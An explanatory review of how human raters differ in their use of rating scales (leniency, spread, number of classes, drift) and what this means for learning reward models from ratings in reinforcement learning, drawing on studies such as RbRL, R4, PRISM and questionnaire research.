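# How human raters use rating scales differently, and what this does to reward learning

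## How ratings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state (for a simulated robot, joint angles and speeds), and a rule called the policy determines which action it takes. In the textbook setting, a reward function gives each step a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over a stretch of behaviour, often with later steps counting a little less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

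For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People can recognise a good result, but it is unclear how to express that as a function of the robot's sensors. The paper's method learns the reward function from human judgements. A person judges short video clips of the policy's behaviour, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that agrees with those judgements. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Each clip shows a trajectory segment, which is a short run of states and actions. The clips in the paper lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over each query. With 700 queries per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated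 robotics tasks.

### Ratings and comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons. A person watched two clips and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to judge. Write R(A) for the return that the reward model predicts for clip A. The authors set the probability that a person prefers A to B at

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

and trained the model until these probabilities fitted the recorded choices. Only the difference R(A) − R(B) matters in this formula. Add 100 to both returns and nothing changes, so a pile of comparisons leaves open whether the better clip was any good.

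The alternative to comparing clips is to rate them one at a time. The rater puts each clip in one of n ordered classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to n − 1 (best), which may also have labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RbRL, a method that fits a reward model to these ratings using boundaries between the classes. One of the paper's objections to comparisons is that a person who sees two poor clips cannot say that both are poor. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) raises the same objection. Its method, R4, uses only the order of the classes.

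Ratings also seem to be quicker to give than comparisons. In a user study by White and colleagues, 20 people made about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. Those ratings had only two classes, good and bad, so the study is weak evidence of how quickly people rate on an eight-class scale.

Both papers add that a comparison carries only one bit of information. A rating on five classes can carry up to 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5), but only if the rater uses all five equally often. A rater who puts 90 per cent of clips in one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other four supplies about 0.67 bits per rating, which is less than a well-chosen comparison supplies.

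The drawback of a rating is that it depends on the rater's own scale. A strict person and a lenient person can agree on which of two clips is better but disagree on the rating each clip deserves. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons for a related reason. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially when judging the movement of simulated robots.

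### The threshold model

A standard statistical model of rating has two steps. First, the rater forms an impression of the clip, a single number u that nobody else observes, called the latent quality. Then the rater compares u with the class boundaries b1 < b2 < … < b(n−1) and reports the class whose interval contains it. The label is 0 if u is at or below b1, 1 if u is above b1 and at or below b2, and so on up to n − 1 if u is above the last boundary. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) uses this model for shoppers who rate items and states its main limitation, which is that one rating shows only which interval contains u.

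People aren't perfectly steady, so the model usually includes a random term. The rater acts on u + e, where e comes fresh each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of label k is then

Φ(b(k+1) − u) − Φ(b(k) − u),

where Φ(x) is the chance that such a random term falls below x, and the missing boundaries at the two ends of the scale count as minus and plus infinity. Suppose there are three classes with boundaries at 0 and 2. A clip with u = 1, in the middle of class 1, gets label 1 about 68 per cent of the time and each neighbouring label about 16 per cent. A clip with u = 0, right on the lower boundary, gets label 0 half the time and label 1 nearly half the time.

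Ratings are most informative for clips near a boundary, because the label probabilities change fastest with u there. A clip far above every boundary almost always gets the top label. Ten clips that a rater finds excellent will therefore all get the top label, which gives hardly any evidence about which is best.

The number u has no natural unit. Applying the same increasing transformation to u and to the boundaries leaves an error-free rater's labels unchanged, so the labels of one such rater only sort the clips into ordered groups. Saying that class 3 is "twice as far" from class 1 as class 2 is requires an assumption about the rater.

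In the example below, two raters score six clips. They agree on each clip's latent quality (on an arbitrary 0–100 scale) and make no errors. They differ only in where they place the boundaries between ratings.

| Clip | Latent quality | Rater 1 (boundaries 30 and 60) | Rater 2 (boundaries 60 and 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 70 | 2 | 1 |
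| F | 85 | 2 | 2 |

The two raters give different labels to half the clips. Rater 1's label histogram, the count of clips in each class, is 2, 2, 2, while Rater 2's is 4, 1, 1. They never rank a pair of clips in opposite orders, though someone who saw only the histograms might think Rater 2 was careless or hard to please. Rater 1's labels distinguish the clips in 12 of the 15 possible pairs and Rater 2's in nine, but only Rater 2's distinguish E from F.

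Reading the two columns as one scale can produce the wrong ranking. Rater 1 gave C a 1 and Rater 2 gave D a 0, which looks like evidence that C is better than D, even though both raters think D is better.

### How scale use can differ

Scale use is how a rater turns u into a label. It includes how many classes the rater has, where the boundaries between them lie, and how those boundaries move over time. The same six clips illustrate the main varieties of scale use, with Rater 1 as the reference.

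A rater who is more lenient overall shifts all the boundaries down together. A rater with boundaries at 20 and 50 instead of 30 and 60 puts B in class 1 instead of class 0, and D in class 2 instead of class 1.

Spread is the distance between the boundaries. A rater with boundaries at 15 and 75 puts four of the six clips in the middle class, whereas one with boundaries at 43 and 47 uses only the two end classes. Survey researchers call such habits response styles. *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* (2016) lists preferring the end points, preferring the middle categories, and using only the positive or only the negative side of the scale.

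A straight line can capture two differences between raters: how lenient they are and how widely they spread their scores. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a separate line for each of 1,394 people who scored language-model answers from 0 to 100: score = α × (reward model's output) + β. The offset β represents the rater's baseline, and the slope α represents how much the rater stretches or compresses the scale.

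Raters can also differ in the number of classes they use. A rater who adds boundaries at 15, 45 and 75 to Rater 1's has six classes and gives each of the six clips a different label. This rater gives a 2 to C, the third-worst clip, while 2 is the highest rating Rater 1 can give. In a 2026 user study, Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose their own scales, and the number of classes ranged from 4 to 12.

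Boundary spacing is a separate difference between raters only when there are four or more classes, because a shift and a stretch can turn any two boundaries into any other two. If one rater has boundaries at 20, 50 and 80 and another has them at 20, 60 and 80, the outer limits are the same, but the second rater has a wider class for middling clips and a narrower one for good clips, and puts D in class 1 instead of class 2. It is hard to know how common this is among people who rate clips. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most survey respondents use response scales linearly or deviate only mildly, and that the deviations have little to do with age, income or similar traits. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from surveys and may not carry over to robot videos.

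Finally, a rater's boundaries can drift. A rater might start with boundaries at 30 and 60, watch the robot improve for an hour, and end with boundaries at 45 and 75. That rater would give clip C a 1 at the start and a 0 at the end. Kharyal and colleagues connect this with "response shift", a term from health research for how people adjust their internal standards over time. White and colleagues mention the rater's fatigue and fading attention as less systematic causes.

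### Scale use, values and error

Raters can differ in all these ways and still agree about what good behaviour is. Their values affect the previous step, u itself. Suppose that in clip C a robot arm moves smoothly but stops short of its target, and in clip D it jerks its way there. A rater who cares most about smooth motion has a higher u for C, while one who cares most about reaching the target has a higher u for D. Changing where these raters place their boundaries would not remove this difference in u.

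Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, build this separation into their model of how people score the harmfulness of an AI system's output. One function turns an item's severity into the severity a particular rater perceives. A second gives the probability that the rater's score reaches a given level. They warn that some raters may use only the ends of the scale and others may cluster their scores around a few values, and that an analyst has to separate these habits from the rater's actual response to severity.

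The third source of different labels is random error, which makes the same person, with the same values and boundaries, label the same clip 1 today and 2 tomorrow.

In principle the three leave different traces:

- With fixed boundaries and no error, scale use alone never reverses a pair. If one rater puts D strictly above C, another rater with the same u may tie them but can't put C strictly above D.
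- A difference in values can reverse the pair, and the reversal comes back when both people see the clips again.
- An error can reverse a pair too, but it has no reason to recur.

Showing raters the same clip twice is a basic check of their consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers rules of thumb for judging the gap between the two ratings. On a five-point scale, a gap of one point counts as consistent, two as marginal, and three or more as inconsistent. On a 100-point scale, the cutoffs between these categories are 15 and 30 points. These rules are meant for cases where nobody has measured how much attentive raters vary on the task. They don't translate well to a three-class scale, where a gap of one already covers half the range.

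Drift can reverse the order of a pair without any change in the rater's values. If a rater gives C a 1 early on and D a 0 after their standards have risen, the labels don't show that they prefer C to D or disagree with anyone who prefers D. Labels also can't always show whether raters differ in their impressions of the clips or in their boundaries. A person who finds every clip 10 points better than Rater 1 does, but has the same boundaries, produces exactly the same labels as a person who shares Rater 1's impressions but has boundaries 10 points lower. This ambiguity doesn't affect the ranking of clips. The ambiguity in Raj's slopes is a bigger problem, because a rater with a small α may compress the scale or may care little about whatever the shared reward model measures.

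### Simulated raters

Many experiments in this field avoid these complications by using simulated raters instead of people. A simulated rater is a program that adds up the simulator's hand-written reward over a clip and rates the clip by comparing this sum, called the environment return, with fixed thresholds. Kharyal and colleagues assign a clip to class k when its return is at least the k-th threshold and below the next one. White and colleagues divide the largest possible range of returns for a clip into equal intervals, one for each class. The labels are free, experiments run quickly, and the experimenter can measure how well the trained policy does because the "true" reward is known.

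In the threshold model, a simulated rater has u equal to the environment return, boundaries that the experimenter chose, and no noise. Every label comes from the same boundaries, so the labels contain no differences between raters' scales. In their offline experiments, where the ratings exist before training starts, Kharyal and colleagues also drew an equal number of clips from each class, which makes the label histogram flat by design. A simulated rater also values only the environment return, while people may value other things. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback, apparently because they had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

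Making simulated raters less perfect helps only in part. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates teachers who choose somewhat randomly between clips, make outright mistakes 10 per cent of the time, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or call similar clips equal. These habits affect how teachers compare clips, but none gives two teachers different rating scales. Kharyal and colleagues tested noisy ratings by randomly moving a share of the labels up or down by one class. This imitates error but not leniency, because a lenient rater's labels all move in the same direction. In some experiments, their simulated rater changes its classes from fine distinctions among poor clips to coarser ones, but on a schedule they wrote in advance.

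A programmer could give ten simulated raters ten sets of boundaries, but this would test only whether a training method copes with the differences the programmer thought of. Measuring how much real raters differ, and in which of the ways above, requires data from people. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which small batches of expert labels disagreed with synthetic ones at a high rate, which suggests that simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people. Using simulated raters is also common. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of comparison-based methods published from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

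## What raters do with a scale

Kharyal and colleagues let participants in their user study of R4 choose how many rating classes to use. A study that fixes the scale in advance can't show what people would choose. Theirs had only eight participants, but it shows how differently people use a scale when they rate robot clips.

### The R4 user study

Seven of the eight people rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper, so five must have rated both. These tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. In Reacher, a robot arm has to move its tip to a red target and hold it there. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to keep hopping forward without losing its balance.

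The researchers trained an agent on each task with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded its behaviour throughout training. They picked clips at random from the whole run, so raters saw both clumsy early attempts and better later ones. Everyone who rated a task saw the same fixed set of clips.

| | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 7 | 6 |
| Length of the agent's training | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes |
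| Clips to rate | 159 | 115 |
| Clip length | 50 steps | up to 200 steps |
| Environment return (mean ± standard deviation) | −13.27 ± 9.02 | 500.54 ± 239.97 |
| Lowest and highest return | −45.03 and −2.86 | 5.67 and 825.51 |
| Classes used per person (mean ± standard deviation) | 6.22 ± 2.30 | 6.57 ± 2.26 |

Hopper clips had to be longer because 50 steps were too few to judge the hopping. A clip ended early if the robot fell, so a Hopper clip's length was a clue to its quality.

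The session took about an hour. Participants read the instructions and practised on as many clips as they wanted, which let them see the range of behaviour before they settled on a scale. They could use any number of classes from two upwards, and the instructions gave 0–1 and 0–9 as examples. They could also extend the scale later, for example by rating a clip −1 if it was worse than one they had already given the lowest rating. They could replay clips, and the instructions encouraged them to skip any they felt unsure about.

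Extending the scale changes what the earlier labels mean. Suppose someone rates 100 clips from 0 to 2 and then gives the next clip −1. Some of the clips already rated 0 may be just as bad, but they keep their old label. If an analyst renumbers the classes so that the lowest is 0, all 100 earlier ratings go up by one, although the rater's opinion of those clips hasn't changed.

Skipping clips may make raters look more consistent than they are. In the threshold model, people are least consistent on clips near a class boundary, and they probably skip these clips most often. The paper doesn't report how often people skipped clips or extended their scales.

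The instructions also explained what good behaviour looked like. In the best Reacher clips, the arm stayed near the target throughout. Next came clips in which it reached the target several times, then those in which it reached the target once and left. In the worst, the arm never got close or moved much too fast. For Hopper, the order from best to worst was hopping several times without a fall, hopping once, standing briefly before falling, and falling at once.

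This guidance gave the participants a shared idea of quality. If two of them still labelled a clip differently, the cause is more likely to be scale use than if they had decided for themselves what the robot should do. However, the study probably understates how much people's values differ.

After the sessions, the researchers randomly sampled 100 of each person's ratings for a task and trained reward models on them. R4 produced better policies from these ratings than RbRL did.

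### Crowded classes and singleton classes

The participants' label histograms were very uneven and differed a lot from person to person. Some classes held many clips, while some people had classes with exactly one clip (singleton classes). Kharyal and colleagues chart the histograms but don't give a summary figure, such as the share of clips in each person's largest class.

The raters of each task worked from the same clips, so apart from the effect of skipped clips, the differences between their histograms must come from where they put their boundaries, what they valued, or error.

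The unevenness is harder to attribute to the raters, since the clips' returns weren't evenly spread either. Suppose a simulated rater divided the range of Reacher returns into five equal intervals. The lowest would run from −45.03 to about −36.6. Given the mean and standard deviation in the table, at most 13 per cent of the clips can have returns that low. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. A flat histogram would have 20 per cent of the clips in that interval, so even a steady rater with evenly spaced boundaries would have produced an uneven histogram on these clips.

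A singleton class can arise when a rater sees one clip that is far worse than everything else and creates a class for it, as the instructions allowed. It can also arise when a rater chooses a wide scale at the start and then rarely needs one of its classes, or when the label is a mistake.

Randomly selecting 100 ratings could also have created some singletons. It isn't clear from the paper whether the histograms count all of a person's ratings or only the 100 used for training. If they count only the 100, a Reacher class that originally held two clips had a 47 per cent chance of ending up with one and a 14 per cent chance of disappearing. A class that originally held one clip had a 37 per cent chance of disappearing. The effect is smaller for Hopper, where the researchers left out at most 15 of the 115 ratings.

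### From 4 to 12 classes

Many rating studies can't detect the spread from 4 to 12 classes per person. White and colleagues designed RbRL expecting people to use the classes in "significantly different proportions", but their user study allowed only two classes. On a two-class scale, raters who agree about the quality of every clip can differ only in where they put the boundary. One person might call 30 per cent of the clips good and another 60 per cent, but neither can show that they would have preferred six classes.

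The fewest classes any participant in the R4 study used was four, even though the instructions gave a two-class scale as an example. The guidance may have contributed to this, because it described four levels of behaviour for each task, from worst to best. Participants may have turned each level into a class and then added finer distinctions where they wanted them. The 0–9 example may also have encouraged some people to use more classes than they otherwise would have.

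The number of classes can also make a person's ratings look more informative than they are. If a rater sorts 100 clips into 12 classes but puts 40 in one, 30 in another, 21 in a third, and one in each of the other nine, the ratings carry about 2.1 bits each on average, less than if the rater had used five classes equally.

### A mismatch in the class counts

The average numbers of classes that Kharyal and colleagues report don't fit the number of raters. Each person uses a whole number of classes, so an average over seven people has to be a whole number divided by seven. The closest possible averages to the 6.22 reported for Reacher are 6.14 (43/7) and 6.29 (44/7). For six people, the closest to the 6.57 reported for Hopper are 6.50 and 6.67.

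The smallest groups that fit are nine people for Reacher (56/9 = 6.22) and seven for Hopper (46/7 = 6.57). The standard deviations also fit these group sizes.

The same study has a similar problem with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that participants filled in after rating to report how demanding the task was. The researchers introduced it after the first three participants, so there should have been five respondents. But the averages for the individual questions (2.29, 1.57, 1.71, 1.29 and 4.86) are all possible with seven respondents and impossible with five.

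These figures may come from a larger group than the eight people the paper describes, or some people may have filled in the questionnaire once for each task. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers released the ratings with a separate label file for each person and task, so counting the files and the different labels in each would show which class counts are right.

If nine people really did rate Reacher and seven rated Hopper, the means and standard deviations also limit how the class counts can be distributed. If the person who used 12 classes was rating Reacher, nobody else rating Reacher can have used more than eight. If that person was rating Hopper, the other six raters must each have used five or six. In either case, one person accounts for the upper end of the 4 to 12 range, and most raters of that task were much closer together than the range suggests.

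### How far the results generalise

Even with nine raters, the average number of classes is uncertain. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for Reacher runs from about four to eight. The range across raters is less reliable than the average, because one unusual rater can change it.

The participants weren't typical of people who rate behaviour for a living. Seven of the eight listed an area of computing or AI as their expertise, including three who named reinforcement learning. Five were between 25 and 30 years old, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. People who know how these systems learn may want to give them finely graded feedback, and may also be more used to numerical scales than most people.

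Participants found the work easy, with an average overall workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the people who used many classes had chosen to do so, so a scale with many classes may not be easy for everyone. Someone who preferred five classes might find 12 tiring.

The five people who rated both tasks could help show whether scale use is a personal habit. If those who used many classes for Reacher also used many for Hopper, it probably is. If their class counts for the two tasks were unrelated, the behaviour on screen would matter more. Kharyal and colleagues don't report this comparison.

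The study also didn't have raters rate the same clip twice, so it can't measure each rater's random error or show directly whether the boundaries drifted. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface intended to help people score consistently. Its users scored the behaviour of a simulated robot that had to press a button. With each new clip, the screen showed four clips the user had already scored, with their scores. Two had the predicted returns closest to the new clip's, and the other two showed the most similar robot movement. Users could revise the old scores and skip clips that were difficult to score.

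About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy this way. The paper refers to two users in one place and four in another, so the test was tiny either way. It compared the results with those from training on the true reward and on a scripted teacher's scores. Neither comparison shows whether the reference clips made people's scores more consistent, because that would require a group who scored without the clips.

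### Leniency on a scale from 0 to 100

Larger datasets exist for language models. PRISM contains conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who scored the models' answers from 0 to 100. Everyone used the same scale, and each person has a stable identifier, so researchers can compare individuals.

Raj fitted each person's line to these scores. He centred the reward model's outputs for each person on zero, so the offset of each line equals that person's average score. After a correction for the limited number of ratings per person, the offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points across people (a variance of 115.7). If the offsets are roughly normally distributed, the average scores of two randomly chosen people typically differ by about 12 points.

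That is a substantial difference in leniency, but it accounts for only a minor part of the variation in scores. Individual scores scatter around the line for the whole population with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Some of the difference in average scores may also reflect answer quality rather than leniency. PRISM participants scored answers from their own conversations, so a person with a high average may have asked easier questions and received better answers. The R4 study avoids this problem because its raters saw the same clips.

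The slopes vary too, with a standard deviation of about 5 points for each unit of the reward model's output. This number is hard to interpret on its own because a unit of reward has no natural size. The correlation between people's slopes and offsets is only 0.09, so lenient people don't spread their scores noticeably more or less widely than strict people.

Demographic information doesn't predict these habits well. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for the number of tests, the only remaining relationship was between gender and the offset, and gender explained just 1.8 per cent of the variation. This agrees with the survey research described earlier. Learning how a rater uses a scale therefore requires looking at that rater's own ratings.

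Some evidence also suggests that these habits last. Lines fitted to a person's earlier PRISM ratings helped predict their later ones, which wouldn't happen if leniency changed completely from one conversation to the next. This doesn't rule out gradual drift.

A fitted line leaves out much of what a histogram would show. Someone who gives only multiples of 10 can have the same slope and offset as someone who uses every whole number. Someone who jumps between 0 and 100 can also have the same line as someone whose scores rise steadily, if their scores average out the same way. We therefore can't tell from these fits how many separate levels people had in mind when they used PRISM's 0–100 scale.

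Two other datasets in the same paper show what studying scale use requires. PluriHarms has 15,000 ratings of harmfulness, also from 0 to 100, from 100 people and 150 prompts. That is exactly enough for every person to have rated every prompt once, a design that would separate leniency from differences in the material much better than PRISM's does. Fitting a line for each person improved predictions on PluriHarms too. HelpSteer2 has ratings from 0 to 4 on five qualities of an answer, but the release doesn't identify individual annotators, so nobody can tell from it whether one annotator was stricter than another.

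### A five-point scale used as two points

The straight-line approach works less well when the scale has only a few steps. Raj tried it on MultiPref, where people expressed preferences on a five-point scale. His formula predicted that giving each rater their own line would reduce the prediction error by 18 per cent, but the actual reduction was about 0.5 per cent. He attributes the gap to the data violating the assumption that the differences between raters and the scatter in their scores follow normal distributions. Labels on a short scale can be far from normal, particularly if people favour its ends.

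An extreme example comes from a pilot reported in *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to ask good questions about research papers. Annotators read a paper and scored questions about it from 1 to 5 on three criteria: effort (whether a question took real thought to answer), evidence (whether it drew on specific content from the paper) and grounding (whether it was about this particular paper rather than papers in general). After a quarter of the work, more than 85 per cent of the annotators' ratings were 1s or 5s.

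The questions themselves may have been either very good or very bad, so we can't conclude from the ratings that people don't want five classes. The questions came from human reviewers and three language models, one of which, Qwen2.5-32B, was especially weak. In later human evaluations with a yes-or-no scale, its questions met each criterion at most 2 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for questions from human reviewers. An annotator who saw many very bad questions would give many 1s on almost any scale.

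The criteria may also have pushed people towards the ends. Whether a question refers to specific content from a paper sounds like a yes-or-no judgment, and it isn't obvious what a 3 would mean. Judging how well a robot hops leaves more room for intermediate answers, which may be one reason the participants in the R4 study used at least four classes. The two results are also compatible because a person can use all five classes and still put nearly everything in two of them.

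The annotators were authors on the paper, so they knew the purpose of the criteria unusually well. The 85 per cent figure pools the ratings from all annotators on all three criteria. Everyone may have favoured the ends of the scale, or some may have used almost nothing else while others spread their ratings more evenly. A separate histogram for each annotator would show which.

Sharma and colleagues replaced the five-point scale with a yes-or-no judgement on each criterion, which they considered simpler and less ambiguous. Because 85 per cent of the five-point ratings were 1s or 5s, each rating could carry at most about 1.7 bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. The change discarded real distinctions if annotators would have given the same questions the same 2s, 3s and 4s a second time, but it lost very little if those rare middle ratings were mostly hesitation between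 1 and 5.

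## Choosing the scale and the clips before collecting ratings

Researchers can partly settle what each rater will mean by a 3 before collecting ratings, through the scale, the instructions and the choice of clips. If they inherit a set of ratings, they have to work this out afterwards. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from questionnaires and may not fully apply to robot videos.

### A fixed scale or a free one

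With a fixed scale, the researcher decides how many classes there are, so all the raters' histograms have the same bars. The raters can still place the boundaries between classes differently, as Raters 1 and 2 did in the earlier example, where both had three classes but labelled half the clips differently. A fixed scale also suits some people better than others. On a five-class scale, a person who sees only three levels of quality can leave two classes empty, which does little harm, but a person who sees nine levels has to merge some of them, and nobody can separate those clips later.

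People seem to use a scale better when they choose it. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, Kutscher and Eid (2024) had 7,042 online workers fill in an eight-item questionnaire about well-being twice, once on a randomly assigned scale of 4, 6 or 11 points and once on whichever of the three they preferred. A statistical model grouped people by how they used the categories. In the "ordinary" pattern, each category is the most likely answer somewhere along the range of well-being, so none is redundant. On self-chosen scales, 55 to 58 per cent of people showed this pattern, which Kutscher and Eid report as an increase of 12 to 15 per cent over assigned scales.

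More than 40 per cent still had some other response style. Kutscher and Eid expected this, because they attribute the problem partly to people's lasting dispositions and only partly to the format. Their participants also chose from three ready-made scales, whereas those in the R4 study could use any number of classes and add more as they went.

Letting raters add classes during the session is riskier, because clips rated before the change keep their old labels. If some of the clips already rated 0 are as bad as those that later get a −1, a training method that ranks every 0 above every −1 will learn a difference that doesn't exist.

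Correcting the earlier labels takes little work if it happens straight away. A new class at the bottom affects only the clips in the old bottom class, so the interface can show those again and let the rater move any that belong lower. Without this step, the analyst at least needs a record of when the scale changed, so that the labels before and after can be treated as coming from two different scales. Good practice clips should reduce how often the scale has to be extended.

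### How many classes

White and colleagues tested how the number of rating classes affects RbRL. One of the authors rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, on scales with two to eight classes, and they then ran RbRL three times with each scale. Policies did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that a rater can attach a concrete meaning to each of a few classes but struggles to do so consistently with many.

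This is weak evidence about raters. It comes from one person who knew the method well, and with only three runs per scale, chance could have strongly affected the results. The drop at eight classes may not come from the rater at all. A long scale can't confuse a simulated rater, yet in White and colleagues' simulated experiments, results were also worse with more classes on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, though they were better on another task, Walker. Kharyal and colleagues likewise found that RbRL's results on simulated Reacher ratings depended heavily on the number of classes, while R4's barely changed.

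Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, ran RbRL on six tasks with three to six classes, ten times each. The table gives the average return and its standard error.

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-balance | 342 ± 48 | 403 ± 61 | 350 ± 40 | 307 ± 40 |
| Ball-in-cup | 706 ± 104 | 789 ± 85 | 698 ± 105 | 829 ± 58 |
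| Finger-spin | 531 ± 31 | 512 ± 24 | 558 ± 45 | 560 ± 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 163 ± 42 | 239 ± 35 | 205 ± 16 | 235 ± 46 |
| Walker | 633 ± 49 | 606 ± 44 | 723 ± 41 | 798 ± 29 |
| Quadruped | 454 ± 89 | 308 ± 62 | 228 ± 40 | 200 ± 46 |

The best and worst scales differ by more than two standard errors only in Walker and Quadruped, and the differences go in opposite directions. The position of the class boundaries also matters. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divided an assumed maximum return for a Cheetah clip into equal classes and varied that maximum. With one version of the training formula, a maximum of 25 worked best for two classes and 20 for six. A second version was less sensitive to the maximum. Changing the number of classes also moves the boundaries, so the result of a test that does this partly depends on where the boundaries fall.

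Questionnaire researchers have studied how people use rating scales for much longer. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.86 to 0.89 for scales with two to four points, peaked at 0.94 for eight and nine points, and fell to 0.90 for 101. People liked the 10-point scale best, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales.

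Other work puts the useful limit a little lower. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) compared formats for personality questionnaires and found that precision was lower with two to five options and did not improve beyond six. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises an older review by Cox, who thought that two or three options were too few, that more than nine were not worthwhile, and that no single number was right in all circumstances.

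There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, a questionnaire scale is reliable if it distinguishes people from each other, so a person who is lenient on both occasions helps to produce a high correlation. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* warns that individual habits of scale use can inflate reliability in this way. Reward learning needs a scale on which one person reliably distinguishes clips, and leniency doesn't help with that. Second, the differences are small. Going from four points to eight raised Preston and Colman's correlation by only 0.05, and they found no statistically significant differences in how well the scales predicted people's overall rating of the shop or restaurant.

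Five to seven classes is a sensible default, but it has not been established for robot clips. Wu and colleagues propose a more principled method as future work: setting the boundaries using the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. The threshold model shows how this might work. If quality is measured in units of the rater's random error, a clip in the centre of a middle class w units wide gets that class's label with probability 2Φ(w/2) − 1. This is 38 per cent for a width of one unit, 68 per cent for two and 87 per cent for three. If the clips span about ten units, five classes of two units each would give fairly consistent labels.

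The unit is hard to measure because a researcher can't make a hop one per cent better the way a psychologist can make a light one per cent brighter. The researcher would need repeated ratings or comparisons from each rater, and the result would differ between people and tasks. Unsteady labels still have some value. An analyst can merge narrow classes after the session but can't split wide ones, so when in doubt it is better to include an extra class.

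### Words, example clips and vignettes

Numbered classes are hard for raters to interpret without names. White and colleagues suggest names such as "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good". Names make it easier to remember what each class is for, but raters may still have different standards, so one may call a hop "good" when another would call it "very good".

People rating language models may not agree on what they are judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each annotator can be consistent, so showing them the same answer twice won't reveal the disagreement. Descriptions of behaviour are safer than adjectives, provided they describe what the researcher wants. For example, "hops several times without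 falling" leaves less to interpretation than "good".

Example clips give raters more guidance. White and colleagues showed participants videos of desired and undesired behaviour before their user study, because none of the participants had seen the tasks before. Labelling each example with a rating ("this is a 2") also pulls everyone's boundaries between ratings towards the same places, but the researcher chooses those places. If the labelled examples favour smooth movement over reaching the target, raters may copy that preference, and their ratings will then reflect less of their own judgement.

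Anchoring vignettes measure differences in scale use instead of trying to remove them. In health surveys, respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who can walk 200 metres before tiring, on the same scale they use for their own health. If one respondent calls that person's mobility "good" and another calls it "poor", the two probably mean different things by the words. For clips, everyone can rate a small fixed set without being told the answer. In the six-clip example, Rater 1 gives clip C a 1 and Rater 2 gives it a 0, so they place at least one boundary between ratings differently.

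The method assumes that all raters see the same quality in a vignette, and that each rater applies the same boundaries to vignettes as to other clips. The first assumption fails if a clip sets one value against another, like the arm that moves smoothly but stops short, so good vignettes differ in something nobody disputes, such as how many times the robot hops before it falls. The second is more plausible for clips than for surveys, where people rate both themselves and strangers, but it fails when a rater's standards drift, unless vignettes appear throughout the session. A clip already used as a labelled example can't also be a vignette, because the rater might just remember its label.

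### Which clips to show

An untrained policy mostly flails and falls, so most clips from early training are poor. Later, once the policy has settled, its clips may look nearly the same. White and colleagues warn that collecting ratings from the current policy over a long run can leave the rating classes very unbalanced, which can harm the reward model.

The mix of clips may also change the labels themselves. According to range-frequency theory, developed by the psychologist Allen Parducci, people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items in the set, and partly by its rank among them. In symbols,

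J = w × R + (1 − w) × F,

where R is the item's position in the range from 0 to 1, F is the share of items that are worse, and w is the weight a person gives to the range. The person then divides J, the overall judgement, into roughly equal classes.

Suppose a clip has a quality of 50 in a set that runs from 0 to 100, so R is 0.5. If most of the set comes from early training, 90 per cent of the clips may be worse. With equal weights, J is 0.7, and the clip gets a 3 on a five-class scale from 0 to 4. If the set instead comes from late training and only 10 per cent of the clips are worse, J is 0.3 and the same clip gets a 1, even though the rater's values and the worst and best clips haven't changed.

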